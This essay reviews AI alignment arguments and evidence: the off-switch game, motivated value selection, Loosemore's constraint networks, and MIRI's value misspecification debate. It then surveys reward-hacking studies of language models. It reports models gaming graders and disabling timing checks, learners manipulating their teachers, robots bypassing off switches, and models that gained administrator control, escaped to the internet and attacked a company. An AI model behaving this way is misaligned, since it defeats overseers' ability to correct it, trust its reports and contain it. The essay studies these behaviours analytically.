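Another round changes nothing, so the network has settled on rejecting the drip. It would still have rejected the drip if the programmers had left out either of the two negative constraints. Without the one about force, the objections would switch off "people will be happy", and "use the drip" would lose its only support. Without the one about objections, "people will be happy" would stay on, but the use of force would still block the plan. Loosemore claimed this advantage when he said that such a system has no single point of failure.

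He answered the worry about manipulation in the same way. The concept of manipulation includes intentional deception, which is linked to harm, and harm is linked to unfriendliness. The machine would therefore class manipulation as forceful even if nobody had listed it. He argued that the machine could misjudge something so badly only if thousands of constraints failed independently at the same time.

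Loosemore's argument is strong if the constraints err independently, but much weaker if their errors have a common cause. Suppose a decision depends on 1,000 equally strong constraints, each with a 20 per cent chance of pointing the wrong way. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least half of the constraints are wrong is less than one in 10⁹⁶. If the errors share a cause, such as a bias in the experience from which the machine learned all the constraints, they may occur together, and the chance could be as high as 20 per cent.

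The outcome also depends on the strengths of the links. If the link between "people will be happy" and "use the drip" had a strength of 10 instead of 3, both atoms would stay on and the drip would go ahead, even with every other constraint unchanged. Another commenter made a similar point by imagining a swarm relaxation machine that decided to sterilise people or let humanity die out. Loosemore asked how all the constraints against such a plan could have disappeared. The commenter replied that they were still there but were outweighed by stronger ones, as they are in people who reach such conclusions.

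Loosemore compared the process to vision. When someone looks at a scene, a thousand clues settle into one interpretation that nearly all of them support, and any strong mismatch quickly attracts attention. His critic answered that a scene has a correct interpretation, whereas people disagree about what is friendly, so it is unclear what the machine should learn. Loosemore's design looks promising for cases like the dopamine drip, which nearly everyone would reject, but it offers less help where thoughtful people disagree.

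Loosemore also published too little to show how a swarm relaxation machine would find its plans. If it searched through millions of plans for the one that best satisfied its constraints, it might find one that exploited errors in those constraints, much as researchers evolved strange images that exploited errors in image classifiers. This might be less likely if each plan grew out of the same settling process. Loosemore said that the mechanisms that made his design safe would also make it powerful, so he kept most of the details private.

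### Learners that steer their teachers

A machine that learns its values by consulting people may have an incentive to influence their answers, so that its present values help to select its future ones. This is called motivated value selection. Armstrong, who used the example of an agent unsure whether to bake cakes or kill people, listed ways a clever learner could influence its teachers. It could put each question to whoever was likely to give the answer its current values favoured, or wait until that person was tired. It could use ambiguous words, ask leading questions, or choose examples that supported its preferred generalisation. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

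To rule it out, he proposed a condition on how the machine's beliefs about its values may change:

Expected P(u is correct), if the machine takes action *a* = P(u is correct) now

Here *u* is any of the utility functions the machine is considering. The rule resembles the one for ordinary evidence, under which anyone who already knows which way the next piece of evidence will move her opinion should have moved it already. A machine that gives cake a probability of 0.5 may ask a question whose answer will change this to 0 or 1, but it must consider the two answers equally likely, so it cannot ask in a way that it expects to favour cake.

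Armstrong then found a case that meets the condition but still goes wrong. The agent knows it can produce three of one thing and one of the other, and that it will learn which is which before it acts. It gives cake and death each a 0.5 probability of being right, so it plans to produce three of whichever is easier and expects a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source is about to tell it that the harder one is right. Once it knows this, it will produce one of the right thing, for a utility of 1, so it would prefer not to be told. The condition is still met, because the overall probabilities of cake and death stay at 0.5 throughout. To rule this case out, Armstrong required the condition to hold given any fact, such as that cakes are easy. He did not know how to build an agent that met this stronger condition, and he thought it might be too strict to be useful.

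His indifferent agent avoids the problem because its programmers compensate it for each approved change. Suppose it expects to score 100 if it keeps its present function, u, and 20 by a new function, v, if it switches. When it switches, its score becomes

v − 20 + 100

On average this equals 100, the score it expected without the change. But a machine that is indifferent to correction has no reason to protect the equipment used to correct it. It might dismantle its off button for raw materials, or build other machines that nobody could correct. It would also give up anything it was going to value later for a tiny gain under its present values. Armstrong accepted that programmers would need to combine indifference with other safeguards.

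### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues at Berkeley looked for a way to give a machine an incentive to seek correction instead of merely tolerating it. They describe a robot that has a plan and three options: it can bypass its off switch and carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that is, whereas the human knows how good or bad the plan would be for her.

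Suppose the plan has a 95 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −100. Switching off is worth zero. The robot compares its options:

Act at once: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

Propose the plan and wait: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5

Switch itself off: 0

The robot waits and gains 5, because the human will stop the plan in exactly the cases where it would have reduced her utility by 100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the other options if the human always chooses what is best for her, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The result depends on the robot treating her decision as information about her utility. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25, so the robot would act at once and expect 4.5.

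Unlike the machine that maximises B001, this robot changes its evaluation of a plan when people object. It behaves much as Loosemore thought the Maverick Nanny should, although it is an explicit maximiser of the kind he distrusted. But the game, which shows how the robot would treat an off switch, assumes that the robot already aims for whatever the human wants. It does not explain how programmers could give the robot that aim.

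The robot also has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain. The next table keeps the values of 10 and −100 but varies the chance that the plan is bad. In the last column, the human stops every bad plan but also stops one good plan in ten by mistake.

| Chance the plan is bad | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for the imperfect human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 8.55 |
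| 1% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 8.91 |
| 0.1% | 9.89 | 9.99 | 8.99 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With a perfect human, the advantage of waiting falls to zero but never below it. With the imperfect human, the robot bypasses the off switch once the chance of a bad plan falls below about 1 per cent. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

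A superintelligence might learn so much about people that it had little uncertainty left and no longer deferred to them. Its confidence would be justified if it had learned correctly, but dangerous if it had settled on the wrong utility function, perhaps because its programmers never included the right one among the possibilities. Such a machine would treat a protest like the toddler pressing the red button. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to tell which plan to propose. In the Berkeley group's simulations, deliberately adding uncertainty made the robot less useful, and more so when it had more plans to choose from.

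Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also pointed out that their robot can learn about the human's utility only from her decision about the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself. A superintelligence with access to libraries, cameras and the internet would have many other sources.

Later work has mostly made these conditions more precise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers cases where the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates her preferences and the robot uses machine learning to estimate her utilities. The robot never disables its switch if she is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave the switch alone. *Why AI Safety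 Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds the requirement that the robot's preferences about outcomes and about shutdown should not depend on each other.

The most worrying extension gives the players private information, which *The Oversight Game* (2025), citing Garber and colleagues, reports can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. A superintelligence would by definition understand many things its overseers did not, so if it saw that a strange-looking plan was good for them, it might expect them to stop it by mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a related finding by Milli and colleagues: when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. Someone who wants a machine that always obeys may therefore have to accept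 a less useful one. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax, and argues that people need to know how serious resistance to shutdown is before they can judge whether the loss is worth accepting.

### Final values that have to fit together

Loosemore expected an intelligent machine to bring its goal into line with everything else it knew. The philosopher Steve Petersen defended this idea more fully in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), which starts from Bostrom's view that programmers cannot write out a complex goal in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" does not specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold paper because the machine had turned all the paper and people into more clips. If only useful paperclips count, the machine has a reason to keep some people around to use them.

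The machine therefore has to work out the details of its goal, which seems to require a further goal to judge them by. To answer this, Petersen draws on specificationism, the view that people reason about their ends partly by making vague ones more specific. Dickens's Scrooge, for example, gives up hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. Petersen sees no sharp line between Scrooge acquiring a new final goal and Scrooge discovering what his old goal of happiness required.

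On Petersen's account, the machine judges possible versions of its goal by their coherence, or how well they fit with one another, with ways of achieving them, and with its beliefs. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself. He compares the process to planning the seating at a wedding, where the host scores how well each pair of guests would get on and looks for the arrangement with the highest total. Swarm relaxation solves the same kind of problem.

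Coherence alone would not make the machine good. Against a similar argument, the philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be perfectly coherent. So Petersen adds that a machine able to copy and rewrite itself would see no sharp boundary between itself and its successors. It would expect them to continue its goals, and should therefore see itself as continuing the goals of its designers. The designers' goals are connected to other people's, so the machine would end up looking for a goal that fitted everyone's. Petersen considers this very close to ethical reasoning.

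The argument is weakest where it moves from successors to designers. Goal preservation gives a machine a reason to make its successors share its goals, but no reason to adopt its designers' goals. Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent. He also made an exception for simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal and "we would still be in serious trouble".

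In his 2020 paper, Petersen proposed a way to build a complex goal out of many simple ones. To teach a machine to value happiness, its designers might reward it for smiles, laughter, contented sighs, dancing, certain brain scans, people's own reports and an absence of coercion. Any one of these would be easy to fake, but he hoped that a machine trying to satisfy them all would look for whatever usually lies behind them.

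The designers would have to decide how much each reward should count. Petersen illustrates the difficulty with Howard Raiffa, an expert in the mathematics of decisions who was torn between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. When a colleague suggested that he apply his own theories, Raiffa is supposed to have replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." Petersen invented some scores for the choice:

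| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

The scores stay the same, but where Raiffa goes depends on the weights. In the interview Petersen cites, Raiffa said that he and his wife did score and weigh ten objectives. They then tested the result by acting for a week as though they had accepted it and seeing how well they slept. Petersen calls the corresponding difficulty for machines the "recipe problem". Cooks can improve a recipe by trial and error, but he fears that the first serious error with a superintelligence would leave no chance to try again.

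## What language models show about each side's premises

Language models have given both sides something to examine besides thought experiments, because nobody has yet made an error with them that was serious enough to rule out a second attempt. A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict human writing and is then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. By 2023, people could describe the dopamine drip to OpenAI's GPT-4, ask whether this was what they meant by happiness, and expect a sensible answer. Arguments soon began over whether such answers proved the early warnings wrong.

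### What MIRI had claimed

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) agreed that nobody at MIRI had thought a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He rejected some people's claim that Yudkowsky had expected machines to lack common sense and that GPT-4 had refuted him. He focused instead on value identification, which means producing an explicit function that can judge any outcome about as well as an ordinary person. A machine could understand human values without giving anyone such a function, because it might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to providing one, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether the outcome is good.

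Barnett had evidence that MIRI once considered this task hard. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Bensinger, wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he called a scene from the film *Fantasia* "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. But MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, says that even if a system understands the intended goals, someone must deliberately build it to pursue them.

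Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a human would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of values because a complicated goal is harder to get into a machine's preferences than a simple one, however well the machine can predict. One reader summarised Barnett's answer, with Barnett's approval, as the claim that a very short message, "call GPT and ask it what's good", now points to roughly human values. Bensinger objected that code for dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers would be just as short, and that nobody thinks it would solve the problem.

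The comparison is partly unfair because a stranger on the telephone would know little about the decision and would think far more slowly than the machine, whereas a language model built into it could follow the machine's reasoning at every step. Bensinger was right, though, that the machine would still need some reason to act on the advice.

Soares thought the hard part had always been picking out concepts that remain good when a powerful machine optimises for them, rather than knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labour whose car has a flat tyre. He did not think ordinary people could pick out such concepts either. Another reader suggested that Barnett meant the values people report when asked, while MIRI meant something closer to coherent extrapolated volition. Barnett had anticipated this, pointing out that Yudkowsky's essay on the Outcome Pump describes the missing information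 as the judgements its owner would make, which sounds like ordinary human values.

Barnett has the better case on the historical question. MIRI's writers described two difficulties, and language models have made one of them look much smaller. But GPT-4's good answers about ordinary outcomes do not show that its judgement would stay reliable under a search for whatever it scores highest. The image classifiers' judgement failed under that kind of search. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he thought there was little strong evidence about how hard it would be to make a machine care.

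A participant in the discussion expressed the remaining difficulty in terms of relative complexity. Write K(V) for the length of the shortest description of human values, V, and K(V | M) for the length of the shortest description available to someone who already has a model of the world, M. Yudkowsky's thesis is that K(V) is large. K(V | M) may be small, because the description can refer to concepts that M already contains. Unfortunately, M shortens the descriptions of other goals as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 20 bits to pick out "what is good for people" and 17 to pick out "what the people rating the answers will approve of". If training favours simpler goals by a factor of two for each bit, it favours the raters' approval by

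2²⁰⁻¹⁷ = 8 to 1

unless some of the training examples distinguish the two goals. Yudkowsky's argument about smiles therefore still applies, but now to the choice among concepts the machine has already learned.

### Two readings of the genie

Barnett also disputed what Bensinger's 2013 essay means. People often cite its title for the idea that a machine could understand an instruction and disregard it. On Barnett's reading, the genie does follow its instructions, because it maximises exactly the utility function its programmers wrote, but it does not care what they meant to write.

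The essay supports him, since it traces the superintelligence's behaviour to a function that programmers wrote into the seed AI. A critic replied that the title was misleading in that case, and that the argument does not apply to language models because they have no hand-written utility function. The critic is right about language models, and the popular reading fits them better, because a language model can receive an instruction in English, explain it correctly and then do something else.

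### Understanding before goals

Bensinger's argument about timing depended on a seed AI getting its goals before it could understand them. Developers of language models reverse that order. A model first acquires concepts such as happiness and consent by learning to predict text, and only then do people reward it for some answers and not others. A participant in the 2023 discussion noted that the program scoring the answers may begin as a copy of the same language model, and so should contain all of that model's knowledge. Armstrong's worry about a goal cut off from the machine's knowledge applies much less to such a design.

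One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to use language this well before it could match people at general science. Bensinger had listed seven problems with telling a machine to do what people mean, and five concerned getting it to understand what they mean. Engineers got past most of that difficulty without finding the general theory of meaning he thought they might need. Ernest Davis's proposal required a period when a machine understands a moral instruction and people can still retrain it, and there is now such a period.

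The new order also weakens the comparison with natural selection. Evolution could hardly have made people care about spreading their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was then about to join Anthropic, observed that language models learn what helpfulness and honesty mean early in their development. He thought this made those concepts more likely, though not certain, to shape the models' motives.

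Yudkowsky considered the central role of language models slightly good news, but the success of neural networks in general very bad news, because nobody can easily see what goes on inside them. He also wanted a superintelligence to value things such as having little impact on the world, which he said people neither value in everyday life nor write about. A critic replied that people do write about such ideas, and that a model's knowledge of them could at least provide a first approximation of a goal.

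### A goal in ordinary language

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the version of 29 October 2026, says that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as interpret the specific instructions they receive. The Spec now has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Bostrom thought that a machine would need no other goal if anyone could code "Do What I Mean", and "faithfulness to human intent" means roughly the same thing.

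The document also explains whose intentions count. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A new part explains how the model should use earlier conversations and other context to judge what someone wants. Loosemore had asked for a machine that took as much context into account as possible, and OpenAI's written policy is much the same.

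Unlike the goals in the early scenarios, the Spec does not tell a model to bring about some state of the world. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls benefiting humanity the company's goal and says that models should follow a chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. A model that followed the chain of command would have no reason to put anyone on a drip, because nobody would have asked it to maximise happiness.

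Training models to follow the Model Spec is harder than writing it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), relayed a Reuters report that current models did not yet fully follow the new version and that OpenAI was exploring new training methods. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), complained that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they teach a model little about hard cases. Yudkowsky's labelled smiles had the same defect, since more than one rule could explain the labels.

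### A model that said its plan was wrong

Developers train models to respect people's wishes, and also to get high scores on tasks that a program can check. Training for scores can teach reward hacking, which means getting the score in a way nobody intended. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes many cases from tests of OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025).

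In one test, o3 had to write fast code, and a scoring program would time it and compare its output with a known correct answer. The code o3 wrote searched for the answer the scoring program had already calculated and returned that. It also disabled a function the program needed for accurate timing, so the code seemed to run almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

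Earlier programs that gamed their scores could not have answered the question. One, which drove in circles to collect points in a boat-racing game, had no concept of a race. Ignorance of what the user wanted also explains some of o3's behaviour, since on certain tasks it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, but it cannot explain the ten times o3 answered "no".

METR also tried adding instructions to a different task, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, reprints the results:

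| What METR added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to keep to the methods its designer had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that the work would help Alzheimer's researchers, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, a difference of 10 percentage points is only two runs, so the table doesn't show that any instruction reduced cheating or that the first one increased it. It does show that o3 usually planned to cheat regardless of the instruction. METR chose a task on which cheating was common, and thought o3 could probably tell that the story about Alzheimer's was contrived. Across HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, METR found cheating in only 0.7 per cent of runs, although its methods may have missed some. The rate was more than 43 times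 as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that let the model read the scoring code.

These results count against the idea that a machine that understands its makers will therefore do what they want. But o3 also differs from the B001 machine, which would cheat whenever cheating scored best and would hide it if necessary. On most tasks o3 did the work honestly, and when it cheated, it often described the trick in the code it wrote. METR's tests gave it no reward for a high score, so its cheating looks more like a habit left over from training than a plan to achieve some final goal.

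Rogero reports an experiment by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research that came closer to testing o3's goals. The researchers trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program would reward. When these conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and this tendency grew as its training progressed.

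A calculation with invented numbers shows how training could have this effect. Suppose honest attempts at a task pass the tests 30 per cent of the time and cheating passes them 90 per cent of the time. A monitor catches a fraction *d* of the cheats and gives them zero. A model that cheats with probability *c* then has an average score of

0.3 × (1 − c) + 0.9 × (1 − d) × c

Without a monitor, the average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.9 as the model cheats more, so training strengthens the habit. Honest attempts earn more reward on average only if the monitor catches more than two-thirds of the cheats. If the task is so hard that honest attempts pass only 5 per cent of the time, the monitor has to catch more than 94 per cent. Rogero cites a consistent finding from the researcher Kunvar Thaman: models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. The monitor also leaves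 the least visible cheats unpunished, and METR warned that training against it could teach a model to hide its cheating.

### How often newer models cheat

By December 2026, some models cheated far less than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

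The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan runs each version five times and counts cases where an agent tampers with the scorer, crosses a boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is a small perverse instantiation by a system that is not superintelligent.

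With so few scenarios, small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, but the uncertainty range for its score is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. It keeps the test questions secret so they don't end up in training data. The published rates don't show whether a model knew it was cheating, so they can't replace METR's question to o3.

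*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set limits. Every model examined sometimes tried to go outside the limits. When AISI asked about these attempts afterwards, the models called them wrong less than half the time, and many had written no reasoning about them at the time. In a few cases, a model considered in its notes whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead. Those cases fit the genie that knows and doesn't care, but they account for only part of the cheating. Other cases look more like a failure to recognise the rule, or to think about it.

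AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that the details of training matter a good deal. Other studies in Rogero's survey disagree about the trend. If greater understanding reliably brought compliance, as Davis and Loosemore had hoped, cheating should have fallen steadily as models improved. The low figure for GPT-6.2 Astra also counts against the view that a machine's knowledge of its makers' wishes could have no bearing on what it did. Developers can evidently train some models to act on that knowledge most of the time.

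Firm instructions now seem to help more than they did with o3. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though eight models still passed some tasks by cheating and four cheated more than before. The improvement is hard to interpret because the warning would also give a model optimizing only for passing a reason to stop cheating.

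### Loosemore's forecasts

Loosemore expected general intelligence to come from something like swarm relaxation, in which many weak constraints settle together, rather than from a system that reasons with explicit statements. This prediction held up well. A language model consists of an enormous number of weighted links, most of its parts have no clear meaning on their own, and it has no stored sentence that serves as its goal. It differs from what he described in that it passes its input through a fixed series of steps instead of letting its parts adjust to one another until they agree. The larger difference is that training adjusts the links to raise a score, so the maximising that Loosemore wanted to keep out of the machine happens in the process that builds it.

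He also thought such systems would be inherently stable, because a serious misjudgement would require thousands of constraints to fail independently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents, using six leading models, in groups whose members could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated when alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. Of the agents that saw a record of an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing.

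Loosemore had claimed that a swarm system would have no single point of failure, but here one bad example was enough to change what most agents did. This counts against his claim even if, as a supporter could say, paying attention to what others do is just the sensitivity to context he wanted.

The constraints also fail together. Rogero describes work at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complicated tasks. In a less serious case, OpenAI rewarded a model for having a "nerdy" personality, and the scoring happened to favour mentions of goblins. OpenAI used the resulting text to train other models, and several of them began mentioning goblins and gremlins excessively.

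Some evidence also supports Loosemore. Carlsmith argued that fairly basic training had produced good behaviour that carried over to many new situations, and that people who learn from the bad incidents should also learn from the good ones. This seems fair, and it counts against the idea that a neural network's good behaviour is bound to break down outside its training. But it does not show that stability is inherent to neural networks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are both neural networks, and one cheated nearly 80 times as often as the other in Gray Swan's tests.

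Loosemore also predicted that a machine prone to erratic behaviour would never become capable enough to be dangerous. Cheating does make models look more capable than they are. In Kouremetis's tests under the ordinary instructions, models passed an average of 41.5 per cent of the tasks, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tried on the same software tests, and METR would not treat the results as a reliable measure of its ability.

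But some of the ability was real. For over two months in 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models exploited one of the company's internal systems, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It closed the gaps and continued training, and within days the models found another way to communicate. They then got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents were involved.

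This episode counts against Loosemore's forecast as he stated it. His reasoning holds for faults that make a machine worse at its training tasks, because training tends to remove them. But cheating survives because it raises the score, so a model can become very capable and still cheat. Loosemore had asked how a machine that ignored its makers' objections could have got through its early development. These models did so because the objections often had no effect on their training scores.

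### From these models to a superintelligence

Most of this evidence comes from models that people can catch misbehaving and retrain. METR called the cheating it saw relatively benign, partly because o3 was so open about it. If a superintelligence hid its aims, a clean record would reveal little about them. Marcus's computer, for example, would have passed any test given while it was still weak.

The tests also do not show that a more powerful model would have long-term goals. Carlsmith saw no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal, though he added that this could change fast. Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's goal-content integrity depend on such goals, and a habit of cheating on programming tasks is not a long-term goal. The evidence therefore bears more directly on whether training gives a model the intended motives than on whether a superintelligence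 would defend the wrong ones.

Carlsmith thought developers should aim for a machine that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and avoid building one they would trust to optimise the whole future. The obedient machine's values could be somewhat wrong without causing a catastrophe, just as image classifiers are useful even though people can construct images that fool them. He still considered it extremely dangerous to rely on machines cleverer than people to turn down opportunities for power if the machines had alien motives. The comparison is reassuring only while nobody is searching hard for inputs that fool the machine, and a superintelligence might come across such inputs while planning.

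In the 2023 discussion, VojtaKovarik accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense. He asked whether this would hold under much stronger optimisation, and said he would change his mind if developers could, without adding input or output filters, make a model that nobody could talk out of its safeguards. Gray Swan measures something close to this. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4 per cent chance of success. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.
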